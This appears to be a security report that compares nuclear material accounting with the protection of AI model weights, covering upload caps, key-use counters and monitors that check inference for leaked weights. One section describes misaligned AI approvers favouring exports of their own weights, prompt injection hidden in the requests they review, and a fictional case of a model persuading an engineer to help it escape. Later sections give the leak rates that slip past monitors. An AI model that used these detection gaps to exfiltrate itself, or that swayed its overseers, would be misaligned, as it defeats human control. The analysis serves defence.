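With *c* at 1 percent and *d* at 90 percent, a bad request has an 11 percent chance of being approved, almost entirely because honest approvers weren't paying attention. Organizations should keep requests rare enough to read and measure *d* by occasionally sending approvers bad requests. Such tests can reveal high failure rates. Pedersen mentions a report that American airport screening had failed 95 percent of its breach tests.

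Engineers are most likely to complain about delay. When the US considered the two-person rule for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, a Defense Science Board task force called it costly and "onerous" in 2009 and thought that it hurt morale by treating everyone as a suspect. The task force suggested that video monitoring could work better. Recording is a weaker safeguard for weights, because a reviewer may discover a theft only after the file has gone, and nobody can call a copy back. A better way to limit delay is to approve each job rather than each step. Two people check and sign the code for a training run once, and the machines can then read the weights millions of times without further approval. Software engineers already expect a colleague to review their code, so this is less insulting than having a chaperone in a laboratory.

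In the catalogue of controls on which the draft builds, NIST tells organisations to consider the danger of waiting for a second approval when public safety needs an immediate response. Few emergencies involving weights require one person to take a copy out. Usually somebody needs to stop something, such as a leak or a misbehaving agent, and one person should be able to do that alone. Restarting can wait for a second person's approval. The power to stop things also needs limits, because emergency and security measures can be misused. Lubitz kept his captain out with a lock that airlines had fitted against hijackers. An emergency switch that let one engineer revoke everybody else's access would allow a repeat of the Terry Childs case, so the switch should cut off access to the weights without locking out the people who could restore it.

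If only two people hold key shares, the company can lose access to its own model when one of them is ill or on holiday. Giving shares to five people, any two of whom can reconstruct the key, solves this but creates ten possible pairs of conspirators. With 50 people there would be 1,225 pairs.

### Can an AI agent be the second person?

An AI model can respond at any hour and read every line of a long code change without losing attention, so companies that find human approval slow will want to use one as the second approver. The two-person rule requires approvers who can recognise a wrong act, and an AI model would meet that condition for complicated code, where human approvers may increasingly fail.

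An AI reviewer's honesty is much harder to establish. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) examines AI systems from a personnel security perspective and concludes that, like people, they vary in trustworthiness and can do harm, especially if an outsider subverts them. An outsider might do this with text hidden in the request that the model is reviewing. A second copy of a model is not an independent check on the first, since copies share the same faults. A misaligned model that approves exports of its own weights has at least a conflict of interest.

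The AI could also influence the human approver. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) includes a fictional scenario in which Marcus, a lab's co-founder and lead security engineer, grows attached to a model that the company is about to replace and decides to save a copy on his own server. Two-party control prevents him from doing this alone, so he has to find a way around it, and the model does get out. If both approvers talk to the same model every day, it could influence both of them, which is another way their independence could fail.

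The NIST text that Thiergart and colleagues quote refers to "two authorized individuals", and their draft requires one of them to be a custodian but doesn't specify whether the other could be software. Until someone has a reliable way to tell whether a model is trustworthy, it is safer to require approval from two people and let the AI only block a request, if it spots something wrong, until a third person has reviewed it. A false alarm then delays the request by an hour, and the worst a subverted model can do is fail to object.

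Agents also make requests. If a custodian's agent asks for an export and the custodian approves it, only one person is involved, so the system should count an agent and whoever runs it as one party. This gets harder to track as agents gain permissions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) models a lab whose coding agents already reach some internal systems, and where a model's access can expand the longer the lab uses it. By the logic of the table above, each expansion is a permission change that needs two people to approve it.

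## How does nuclear material accounting reveal a theft?

Material accounting is meant to reveal a theft that screening and the two-person rule failed to stop, or to give the site good reason to think that none has happened. It works well for sealed containers, which people can count, and much less well for powders and liquids moving through a plant, which they have to weigh, sample and partly estimate.

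### The balance

Each balance covers one area over one period. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material* defines its result as

inventory difference = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The first three terms come from the records and give the amount that should be there. The last is the amount staff measure in a physical inventory. Suppose a fuel plant starts the period with 301 kilograms of uranium-235, receives 200 and ships 180. It should have 321 kilograms left. If staff measure 319, the inventory difference is 2 kilograms. A positive difference means material seems to be missing, and a negative one means the plant seems to have gained some.

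At a site that holds only sealed items, the difference should be exactly zero, and the NRC's *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting* calls any other result a serious problem. At a processing plant, the difference would be zero only by coincidence, because scales and chemical analyses have errors and clerks make mistakes. Powder also sticks to the insides of pipes and gloveboxes (the sealed cabinets in which people handle plutonium), and this residue, called holdup, can build up for years. Scrap is often a mixture that no instrument measures well.

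To judge whether a difference is large, the site estimates its standard error, the typical size of the difference that measurement errors alone would produce. If the errors in the four terms are independent, the standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares. With an error of 0.5 kilograms on each term, that is √(4 × 0.5²), or 1 kilogram. If the errors follow a bell curve and nobody has stolen anything, about two-thirds of inventory differences will be within 1 kilogram of zero and 99.7 percent within 3.

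A small difference neither proves nor rules out theft. The 2 kilograms in the example could be pure error, or a thief could have taken 4 kilograms while errors hid half the loss. The NRC warns that even a difference of zero isn't evidence that nobody stole anything.

### The NRC's detection rules

The strictest American accounting rules are in Subpart E of Part 74 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material*. They apply to the same sites as the conspiracy test described earlier and combine three kinds of check. Category IA is Category I material that someone could carry off easily and use directly in a weapon. Category IB is the rest of Category I, such as items too big to hide or containers that each hold very little.

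| Check | What the site must achieve | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inventory of the whole plant | Standard error below 0.1% of active inventory; investigation of large differences | Every six months |
| Process test, at each step of the work | 95% chance of detecting a sudden loss of five formula kilograms | Three working days for IA, seven calendar days for IB |
| Item check, in a vault | 99% chance of detecting the loss of items totalling five formula kilograms | 30 days for IA, 60 for IB |
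| Item check, elsewhere in the inner area | The same | Three working days for IA, seven calendar days for IB |

Active inventory is the sum of the four terms in the balance, excluding material left untouched throughout the period. In the example it is 301 + 200 + 180 + 319, or 1,000 kilograms, although the plant has only about 300 kilograms at either end of the period. The site must investigate any difference that exceeds both three standard errors and a fixed amount, which is 300 grams for uranium-235 and 200 grams for plutonium or uranium-233. The fixed amounts keep small sites from having to investigate trivial differences.

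At the permitted limit of measurement error, a plant with 1,000 kilograms of uranium-235 in active inventory has a standard error of 1 kilogram and investigates any inventory difference above 3 kilograms. If someone steals 5 kilograms, the expected difference is 5 kilograms, two standard errors above the trigger, so the plant investigates about 98 percent of the time. With 3,000 kilograms, the standard error is 3 kilograms and the trigger rises to 9. The same theft then leads to an investigation only about 9 percent of the time, when measurement error makes the loss look large enough. With 2,000 kilograms, the chance is about 31 percent.

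The percentage limit therefore allows bigger plants to miss bigger thefts. A plant can do better than the limit, and one of any size that kept its standard error to 1 kilogram would have a 98 percent chance of noticing the theft. But most measurement errors grow with the amount measured, so keeping the error that low gets harder as a plant expands.

The process tests work the other way round. The NRC fixes the chance of detection at 95 percent, and the site sets its alarm wherever it has to in order to achieve that:

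alarm threshold = 5 − 1.645 × standard deviation of the test, in formula kilograms

The factor is 1.645 because 95 percent of a bell curve lies above the point 1.645 standard deviations below its centre. If the standard deviation of the measurements at a step of the process is half a kilogram, the alarm goes off at 4.2 kilograms and practically never by mistake. If it is 2 kilograms, the threshold falls to 1.7 kilograms and nearly one test in five raises a false alarm. A site can avoid this by measuring more accurately or by dividing the process into smaller steps, which also narrows the search when material goes missing. Sites must also investigate smaller differences at any step if they exceed both 25 grams and three standard deviations.

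Without the quicker tests, a theft the day after an inventory might go unnoticed for seven and a half months, because the next inventory would start about six months later and the site would then have 45 days to calculate the difference.

The rules make exceptions for some material that would be very tedious to steal. Scrap in large drums is exempt from the process tests if it holds less than a quarter of a gram per litre. A thief who wanted five kilograms of uranium-235 from such drums would have to remove more than 20,000 litres of scrap.

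Other rules help keep the accounting data reliable. Accounting staff must be independent of production staff, and the work of one person or unit must check that of another. At the Luch institute, by contrast, Smirnov kept the records of the uranium he was stealing. Every transfer between people responsible for different areas requires signed documents. Staff must calibrate instruments against national standards, and may not use an instrument for accounting if its control readings drift too far.

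The NRC is rewriting its regulations, but these numbers were still in force in August 2026. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists Part 74 only under a rule that gives some provisions expiry dates and under a proposal about very small reactors.

### Thefts spread over years

A patient thief can keep every loss below the trigger, as Smirnov did. Suppose someone takes 1 kilogram in each six-month period from the plant with a standard error of 1 kilogram. Each inventory has a 2.3 percent chance of leading to an investigation. The site is more likely to detect the theft if it adds up the differences from successive inventories, because the losses accumulate faster than the errors. After *n* inventories, the thief has taken *n* kilograms, but the standard error of the total is only √*n* kilograms if the errors are independent.

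| Time | Stolen so far | Chance that at least one inventory exceeded three standard errors | Chance that the running total exceeds three of its own standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 kg | 9% | 16% |
| 2½ years | 5 kg | 11% | 22% |
| 4½ years | 9 kg | 19% | 50% |
| 8 years | 16 kg | 31% | 84% |

Adding up the differences from each period helps a lot, but slowly. By the time the thief has taken five kilograms, the total has only a 22 percent chance of revealing the theft. The real odds could be better, because the closing stock of one period is the opening stock of the next, so an error in measuring it cancels out of the total. But they could also be worse if a scale is badly calibrated, since it gives the same error every time and those errors add up as fast as the thefts do.

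Subpart E therefore requires a trend analysis for each process step, and a site that has to investigate an inventory difference must compare it with earlier ones. Statisticians have developed more refined tests for this. *Sequential Test Procedures for Inventory Differences* (Emeigh, Kern and Goldman, 1985) simulates two of them on a hypothetical uranium conversion plant under different patterns of loss. One is Page's test, which keeps a running total but resets it to zero whenever it goes negative, so that years of innocent gains can't hide a later run of losses. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) combines the accounts with readings from instruments on the process.

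The NRC considers physical inventories the most reliable way to detect slow losses, but they don't necessarily detect them quickly. In *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material*, Kikuchi (2017) argued that accounting systems still needed a timely, quantitative test for slow theft by insiders.

### Counting sealed items

Much of the uncertainty disappears once material is in a sealed container. Staff measure the contents once, a second person confirms the result, and a seal shows whether anyone has opened the container since. Staff can then confirm that the material is still there by finding the container, checking its number and looking at the seal, without measuring the contents again.

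The NRC's 1995 guidance to sites, *Standard Format and Content Acceptance Criteria for the Material Control and Accounting*, calls for every item to have a unique identity that nobody could falsify without being promptly detected. It recommends using the number on the seal as that identity, since nobody can alter it without leaving a visible mark. It discourages reusing numbered containers unless detailed records show what was in them and when, because two different contents would otherwise share an identity.

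Much of the guidance concerns the seals, because a thief with a spare could open a container and reseal it. Ideally one person, and at most three, control the supply. They may not apply or destroy seals, and they keep the log locked up separately from the seals. Staff who apply seals should get no more than a day's worth at a time. The manufacturer must also promise to protect its dies. These precautions address theft of the seals, but they don't make a seal harder to defeat, and researchers have defeated all 120 types they tested. That is one reason to keep sealed containers in a vault as well.

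If a site relies on a vault instead of seals, the two-person rule applies inside it, and someone must also watch by camera. The camera operator must watch about a fifth of the time, and can look away for up to five minutes at a time if the people in the vault can't tell when they are being watched. Staff normally measure unsealed material again when it leaves the vault, partly to detect whether someone has swapped it for something else.

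The rule allows each check to cover a random sample of items, provided the sample has a 99 percent chance of including at least one missing item if items totalling five formula kilograms are gone. The sample size depends on how many containers a thief would have to take to get that much. The table assumes 500 identical containers and a check that never overlooks a missing one.

| Formula kilograms in each container | Containers a thief must take to get five | Containers staff must check |
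|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 183 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 450 |
| 5 | 1 | 495 |

Staff need to check only a small sample of containers if each holds little nuclear material, but they have to check nearly all of them if a single container holds enough for a Category I theft.

Shipments are checked separately because material in transit isn't in any plant. The sender and receiver each measure the material, and the receiving site investigates if the results differ by more than twice the standard deviation and also by more than the larger of 0.5 percent of the amount or 50 grams. The measurements must also be investigated if the total difference over six months exceeds the larger of one formula kilogram or 0.1 percent of everything received. This second limit helps detect theft spread over many shipments. If someone took 90 grams from each of fifty 20-kilogram shipments within six months,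 no single shipment would reach the 100-gram limit, but the total of 4.5 kilograms would be well above the six-month limit of 1 kilogram.

### Accounts that guard against the state

The IAEA also checks nuclear accounts, but to find out whether a government that has promised not to build nuclear weapons is secretly diverting material from its own civilian plants. Lyman (2005) points out in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* that the agency has no formal authority over theft by employees. Each state has to deal with that itself.

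The arithmetic is the same, and the agency calls the inventory difference "material unaccounted for". But while an American plant's own accountants can usually assume that its management is honest, the inspectors can't assume that anyone at the site is, so they take some of their own measurements and add seals and cameras. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), they make quick, rough measurements of many containers to detect a large amount missing from a few, then measure a random sample much more carefully to detect a little missing from many. They typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material.

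The two systems also look for different amounts. The IAEA's unit is the "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for its first bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect a sudden diversion of that much within a month, with a probability of 90 to 95 percent and a false alarm rate below 5 percent. The NRC's threshold is five formula kilograms, so American sites have to look for losses a quarter of the IAEA's amount for plutonium and a fifth for uranium-235.

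An insider who steals for a foreign government fits neither system neatly. Lyman thinks that such cases make the distinction between states and other thieves increasingly artificial, and that better national accounting of nuclear material would help detect theft by either.

### Large amounts that went missing on paper

The best-known American case is the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), which made nuclear fuel in Apollo, Pennsylvania. In 1965 over 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms) of highly enriched uranium turned out to be missing. Many people have suspected that it went to Israel's weapons programme. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated the industry, surveyed the plant and found no evidence of theft, but couldn't rule it out (*Control Over Enriched Uranium*, 1966). A secret review by Congress's audit agency in 1978 didn't settle the question either (Federation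 of American Scientists, *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*, 2010). One explanation is that the company had understated its processing losses, contract after contract, since it opened in 1957. The shortfall would then have become obvious only when little uranium was left in the plant to hide it.

Most discrepancies have been less mysterious. Nuclear Fuel Services (1979) ran a uranium plant in Erwin, Tennessee. In June 1979 it wrote to the NRC that its latest inventory difference had exceeded the plant's limit of error, although that limit met the rules. A year later, an unusually large amount of weapons-grade material was unaccounted for at Rocky Flats, the government's weapons plant in Colorado. GAO's *Alleged Missing Nuclear Material From DOE's Rocky Flats Weapons Production Plant* (1980) found no evidence that anyone had removed it.

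Japan has had the largest recent discrepancies, at two plants in Tokai. One made fuel from plutonium and uranium oxides. Soon after it opened in 1988, its operator noticed that plutonium was sticking inside the gloveboxes, and by 1994 the material unaccounted for had reached about 69 kilograms. Instruments outside the boxes could measure the residue only to within about 15 percent, or some 10 kilograms. That is more than a bomb's worth, so the IAEA couldn't rule out a diversion, even though the missing plutonium was probably all stuck in the equipment. It asked the operator to cut the boxes open. The operator refused until an advocacy group made the discrepancy public, and then spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing the boxes. In November 1996 it announced that less than 10 kilograms remained unaccounted for.

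The other Tokai plant extracted plutonium from spent reactor fuel. In January 2003 the government admitted that the plant had recovered 206 kilograms less than it should have since 1977. In April it revised the figure to 59 kilograms, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). The science ministry said that 106 kilograms had gone into liquid waste, 29 had decayed, and 12 were probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes. Both the ministry and the IAEA concluded that nobody had diverted any plutonium. But IAEA sampling had shown by 1998 that the operator was mismeasuring the waste, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, and the correction took about five more years. Lyman doubts that anyone could know the breakdown so precisely, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure. The ministry's explanation may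 well be right, but the remaining 59 kilograms would be enough for seven bombs by the IAEA's measure.

Residue can also hide material that the operator has lost track of. When the French fuel plant at Cadarache closed in 2004, its operator estimated that about 8 kilograms of plutonium remained in the gloveboxes. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, report that by October 2009 workers had recovered 22 kilograms and expected the total to reach as much as 39. If the total was 39 kilograms, someone could have taken 31 before the clean-up and workers would still have found the 8 that the operator expected.

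No one proved a theft in any of these cases, but they show how long a large discrepancy can remain unexplained. A real theft of the same size could have gone unexplained for just as long.

A leak at the THORP reprocessing plant in England tested how quickly accounting can detect a real loss. A pipe broke and released liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium inside the plant. The accounting staff spotted an anomaly in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began, and it took another month to find the cause. Euratom, the European inspectorate, aims to detect the loss of a single bomb's worth within a month. Its inspectors had access to the same accounts but raised no alarm. The accountants still noticed the problem before the safety staff did, because several leak detectors weren't working.

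### Can accounting meet its goals?

Kuperman and colleagues argue that at large plants it can't come close. Their argument starts from a formula that the IAEA once used for the smallest loss that accounting can reliably detect:

smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative measurement error × plutonium processed between inventories

The smallest loss that accounting can detect 95 percent of the time, with false alarms kept to 5 percent, is 3.29 (twice 1.645) times the measurement error. For a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, the size of Japan's Rokkasho plant, with a measurement error of 1 percent and one inventory a year, that loss is 246 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than thirty bombs. The figure implies that about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium pass through the plant each year. Under the same assumptions, the theft of enough plutonium for one bomb would set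 off an alarm about 6 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if nothing had been taken.

The IAEA has acknowledged that it can't meet its original goal at such plants. It temporarily used a looser target, based on what its measurements could detect, and then dropped it. Lyman suspects the agency may have wanted to hide how poor the results were. Shirley Johnson, who used to run the agency's Rokkasho project, accepted the basic problem in a 2009 report. She put the measurement uncertainty at 80 kilograms a year and called for extra measures, including random short-notice inspections.

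Weekly inventories would lower the smallest detectable loss at the same plant to about 4.7 kilograms, but a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, which would leave the operator no time to run it. Operators can estimate the contents of tanks and pipes while the plant is working, but this may not catch a loss. THORP's owner had described its system for doing this as fully operational in 2001, about three years before the leak. Frequent tests also produce more false alarms, between two and three a year if each weekly test has a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Operators who get used to false alarms may start to ignore alarms, as the guards at Y-12 apparently did. A calibration error that repeats every week can also help hide a slow theft.

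Defenders of the system say that nobody relies on accounting alone. *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, reports the government's argument that seals and surveillance also count, but responds that the material balance is still the core of the system. Kuperman and colleagues add that cameras and seals can't cover all the pipes, valves and tanks in a reprocessing plant.

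The critics have the better case when a government itself might divert the plutonium. It controls the building, employs the staff and can delay inspectors. If the inspectors take their own measurements, the accounts are the main thing it can't easily fake, so accounts that can miss thirty bombs' worth of plutonium are a poor safeguard.

The criticism is weaker for the thefts that Subpart E is meant to catch. The subpart excludes reprocessing plants, where measurement is hardest, and much of the material it covers is in sealed items, which staff can count almost without error. An insider also has to get the material past the guards. Accounting helps there even when its own chance of detecting a theft is modest, because it pushes a careful thief towards small amounts and therefore many trips. If exit checks catch a small amount one time in ten, a thief who makes twenty trips has an 88 percent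 chance of being caught at least once.

Accounting may also deter people who don't know how large the errors are. It will deter fewer of those who do, and the person who keeps the accounts knows the size of the errors best. The argument about repeated trips applies to that person too, but it depends on working exit checks, which Luch didn't have.

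## Can accounts be kept of weights, which can be copied?

Comparing recorded stock with measured stock can reveal missing plutonium, but it cannot reveal that a model's weights were copied, because copying leaves the stock unchanged. Accounts can still help if they track something that a theft changes. The best candidates are the uses of the keys that decrypt the weights and the amount of data that leaves the machines holding them.

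### Why the balance fails

Suppose a lab starts the month with 12 copies of a model, makes 3, deletes 5 and finds 10 at the end. The inventory difference is 12 + 3 − 5 − 10, or zero. If an engineer also made a copy and took it home, the staff would still find 10 and the difference would still be zero. Counting files involves no measurement error, so better instruments wouldn't help.

Counting can find a different problem, the extra copies that staff leave around inside the company. A nuclear accountant looks for a shortage, but a lab's accountant would look for a surplus:

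stray copies = copies found − copies on the register

Extra copies are harder to find than missing containers. An accountant with a list of 500 containers knows where each one should be, but someone looking for stray copies of the weights has to search every disk the company owns or rents, and can't search a thief's disk at all. Finding no stray copies means a thief has fewer places to steal from, but it is not evidence that the weights are still secret.

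### A register of copies

The counterpart of a nuclear site's item control is a register of every authorised copy of the weights. Each entry would give the copy's location, custodian, purpose and deletion deadline. The register is only manageable if there are few copies. RAND lists "centralizing all copies of the weights" on a limited number of monitored systems as an SL2 measure and a precondition for many of the other controls.

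A file's cryptographic fingerprint is harder to falsify than the number on a seal, but two copies of the same weights have the same fingerprint. A lab can distinguish the copies by encrypting each under a different key, which gives each encrypted file a different fingerprint. If one of these files turned up outside the company, investigators would know which copy it came from, provided the thief hadn't decrypted it.

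A lab that saves a snapshot every hour during a 90-day training run creates 2,160 files, each with its own fingerprint, so software has to make each entry in the accounts as it writes the file. A search by fingerprint won't find a copy re-saved at lower precision, a routine step that changes the whole file, so the search should also cover any very large file outside the approved locations.

A busy service may load the same weights onto thousands of machines, which are added and removed as demand changes. Listing each machine as a separate item would make the important entries hard to find. Nuclear accountants draw a boundary around an area of a plant and measure what crosses it, and a lab could do the same with an enclave that holds weights. As in a plant, the person who keeps the register shouldn't also have custody of the copies.

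### Seals and shipments

Encryption stops a person without the key from reading a file, but unlike a seal, it does not show whether a thief has copied the file. The evidence has to come from where the file is decrypted. Hardware attestation, a chip's signed proof of what it is running, is meant to provide it.

Thiergart and colleagues describe a scheme in which the manufacturer burns a secret identity key into each AI chip. When the chip starts, it records the firmware it has loaded and signs the record with a protected key. A remote system can check the signature to confirm that the chip is genuine and running approved firmware before sending it the encrypted weights.

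The weak points resemble those of seals. Someone who stole a chip maker's signing keys could pass off a fake chip or malicious firmware as genuine, much as a thief with a seal maker's dies could make duplicate seals. Thiergart and colleagues also worry about chips that an attacker has altered during manufacturing. They want labs to test a sample of chips on arrival, for instance by checking that the chips reject unsigned code. Seals have a poor record, and the first chips with these features may not do much better.

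Checks on shipments carry over more closely to weights. When a lab sends weights on a drive, the sender and receiver can each compute the file's fingerprint. The two must match exactly, whereas small differences are normal for nuclear material. A match rules out damage and substitution but not copying, because someone can copy the drive on the way without changing it. By contrast, if a shipment of plutonium weighs the same on arrival, nobody has taken a useful amount. To protect against copying, the lab can encrypt the weights and send the key separately, only after the drive has arrived.

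### Counting the uses of a key

A key is even easier to copy than the weights, since a typical one is 32 bytes long and fits on a sticky note. But a company can generate it inside a tamper-resistant device and never let it out. The key then stays in one place, as a piece of metal does, and the device can record every use on a counter that only goes up. This is the closest thing to a conserved quantity that weights have, and it allows a real balance:

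unexplained uses = uses counted by the device − uses matched to approved jobs

Suppose the counter reads 41,210 at the start of the week and 41,873 at the end, which makes 663 uses. The records show 640 machines that loaded the model and 22 approved exports, which leaves one use unexplained. The company should find out why. Counting uses involves no measurement error, so the number left unexplained should be exactly zero, as it should be when counting sealed containers in a vault.

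The count has two weaknesses. An insider who can create jobs could make a theft look like an approved job, so the people who approve jobs shouldn't be able to change the records alone. The more serious weakness is that if the device sends decrypted weights to an ordinary server, whoever controls that server can copy them while the counter shows one legitimate use. The count is therefore only as reliable as the protection of the place where decryption happens. RAND recommended in 2024 that the industry develop devices like hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant boxes in which banks keep their keys, with an interface built for machine learning. If such a device could run a model and release only its answers, using the key would not expose the weights.

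Backups of the key also undermine the count, because somebody could use a backup where there is no counter. RAND's SL5 benchmark therefore has a policy of irrecoverable keys. The drawback is that a broken device makes every copy encrypted under its key unreadable. A company can guard against this by keeping another copy of the weights at a second site, under a different key with its own counter.

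Deliberately destroying an encryption key makes every copy of the weights encrypted under it useless at once, including copies that nobody registered. Nuclear accountants have no equivalent way to deal with unregistered material. Destroying the key doesn't affect a copy that somebody has already decrypted.

### Metering what leaves

Nuclear plants also monitor material as it moves through the process. For weights the equivalent is a meter on the cable out of the enclave, preferably combined with hardware that can't send faster than a set rate. In 2024, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* set out the case for such caps. Redwood is an AI safety organisation. Because weights are so large, a limit that thieves of emails would never notice could hold up a thief of weights for months. The time is

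seconds to send the file = 8 × size in bytes ÷ rate in bits per second

The table applies this to a file of 1 TB, or 500 billion weights at two bytes each. The last column shows how much text could leave under the same cap, at about two bytes per token.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to send 1 TB | Tokens that can leave per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 540 billion |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 54 billion |
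| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 5.4 billion |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 2½ years | 540 million |

A model used only by the company's own staff could work under a tight cap. If 500 researchers and their AI agents each needed 10 million tokens of output a day, the daily total of 5 billion would just fit under 1 megabit per second. But the times in the table assume that the thief sends the file unchanged. A thief who accepted a version at a quarter of the precision would have only a quarter as much data to send, which would cut 93 days to 23. A lab should therefore set the cap according to the smallest version of the model that would still be worth stealing.

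Redwood suggests several separate meters on the outgoing fibre, some made by unusual processes so that one hidden flaw wouldn't defeat them all. It also wants a single entrance to the data centre and searches of everyone who leaves, because limiting network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive. The post gives a rough 25 percent chance that the approach would cheaply force attackers to break in physically, and a 60 percent chance that it would at least be useful. Some experts whom RAND interviewed that year thought rate limits were an excellent tool that would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. Much of the disagreement may have been about different models, since a cap that suits an internal research model would cripple a popular chatbot.

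Thiergart and colleagues don't give a figure for the cap in the SL5 draft. They tell companies to calibrate it to the size of the model, and acknowledge that it works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Companies can send less data out by keeping more of the work inside the enclave. For example, they could discard the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, or have the protected model write only a high-level plan that a weaker model outside carries out.

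Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. At 1 megabit per second, a 2 TB file would take half a year to send, but a courier could drive it across town in an hour, which is equivalent to 4.4 gigabits per second. The rule makes accounting easier because drives are physical objects. Staff can number them, lock them up and notice when one is missing, so the old accounting methods work again.

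The burden falls on companies that train one model at several sites. If they exchanged drives once a day, as the draft speculatively suggests, they could combine results across sites only about 90 times in a 90-day run, whereas ordinary training combines results many thousands of times. Two sites swapping drives daily would also make 180 shipments over the run, each needing a register entry, two approvals and a fingerprint check. A company might prefer to build one very large site instead.

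### The traffic of a public service

Companies that serve the public send out far more text than a tight cap allows. A leading company could plausibly send out a trillion tokens a day, which is about 2 TB, or 185 megabits per second on average. At that rate, a 1 TB file could leave in 12 hours. *text compression can help secure model weights*, a 2026 blog post, estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. Both figures are an outsider's rough estimates, and one commenter put each at 1 to 10 TB.

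A thief who took the whole capacity would cut off every customer, and somebody would notice. Taking a small share is safer, so the company needs to know how much traffic it can't explain:

unexplained traffic = bytes measured on the cable − bytes that the approved answers should need

If 1 percent of the 2 TB is unexplained, that is 20 GB a day, and a thief who stayed within that amount could copy the whole file in 50 days. Cutting the unexplained share to 0.1 percent would extend this to 500 days.

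Unexplained traffic in a service is similar to measurement error in a nuclear plant. It grows with the number of customers while the weight file stays the same size, so a large service, like a large plant, can miss a large theft. In a plant, the error comes mainly from measuring the material that is there. A network meter can be accurate to the byte, so the error in a service comes mainly from estimating how much traffic there should have been, given failed connections, resent messages and maintenance.

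Compressing the answers would shrink the problem. If each side of the boundary has a copy of the same small model, both copies predict the same next token, and the sender has to transmit only enough to correct the predictions. One copy sits outside the enclave, so the small model has to be one that the company can accept losing. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real chatbot conversations. A standard compression program reduced them to 77 percent of their original size, a small language model to 18 percent, and versions of the small model tuned to particular topics to 9 percent. At 9 percent, the trillion tokens would need about 0.18 TB a day, and under a cap set at that level, stealing the 1 TB file would take five or six days instead of 12 hours.

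They also tried a much more extreme method, in which a small model drafts an answer and sends the large one ten yes-or-no questions about it, so that only ten bits leave the enclave. On problems that the large model could solve and the small one couldn't, this method got between 7 and 72 percent right, depending on the subject. The blog post says the method isn't ready for production. Even if it were, customers paying for the best model might object to getting a weaker model's answers with corrections.

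### Checking the answers

Metering can't detect data hidden inside answers that are normal in size and number. To look for hidden data, researchers have a trusted server repeat the computation behind an answer and compare the results. The company can record the random numbers the model used to choose its words, so the results should match. They don't match perfectly because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, and this limits how well the method can detect hidden data.

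In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues measured the noise in openly available models with 3 to 30 billion weights. For one of the largest, they calculated that, with checking, an attacker could use less than 0.5 percent of the traffic without being detected. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model from a system with about 1 TB of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

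In a later experiment, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*) found that between 0.4 and 1.75 percent of tokens from honest servers failed to match, depending on the model. Because an answer contains many tokens, between 41 and 87 percent of honest answers had at least one mismatch, so an alarm that went off at every mismatch would be useless. Even a stricter rule based on the earlier study's thresholds raised a false alarm on nearly every run of 250 honest answers.

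Their solution resembles the running totals that nuclear statisticians use to detect slow thefts. The monitor starts with a score of 1, raises it after a suspicious answer, lowers it after a normal one, and sounds an alarm if it reaches 200. The chance that it ever gives a false alarm is provably at most 1 percent, however long it runs, as long as the customers' questions and the servers' software stay like those used to calibrate it. An update may therefore require recalibrating the monitor, much as a plant recalibrates its scales.

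In tests on four models, the monitor never raised a false alarm and detected a simple simulated theft every time, typically after 6 to 14 answers. A better-informed attacker who leaked more slowly was harder to detect. On one model, the monitor missed a leak of 0.03 bits per token through all 250 answers of the test. At a trillion tokens a day, that rate would leak 3.8 GB daily, or a 1 TB file in about nine months. A real service would check far more than 250 answers and might eventually catch the leak, but not if it stayed within the model's normal noise, because then there would be no excess to add up.

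Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that checking can limit the channel but can't close it. Rinberg and colleagues add that their check gives no protection if the model reveals its weights in its normal answers, because the trusted server would reproduce the same text. This gap matters if AI models count as potential insiders. The trusted server also needs the weights, so it holds one more copy to enter in the register and protect.

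### Delay and late alarms

A company can't get stolen weights back the way a plant can recover uranium, so a late alarm is much less useful to it. The alarm could still help the company identify the insider and protect its next model.

The alarm therefore has to come while the file is still leaving. That requires

file size ÷ leak rate > time to notice + time to stop the leak

If a company needs three days to notice and stop a theft, a cap of 31 megabits per second or less keeps a thief from getting all of a 1 TB file out. If it needs two weeks, about as long as the contractors who reached Anthropic's unreleased model went unnoticed, the cap has to be below 6.6 megabits per second, or below 1.7 if the thief would settle for the quarter-size version. The NRC gives sites three working days to detect the loss of the most attractive nuclear material, but at 100 megabits per second the weights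 would be gone about two days before that deadline.

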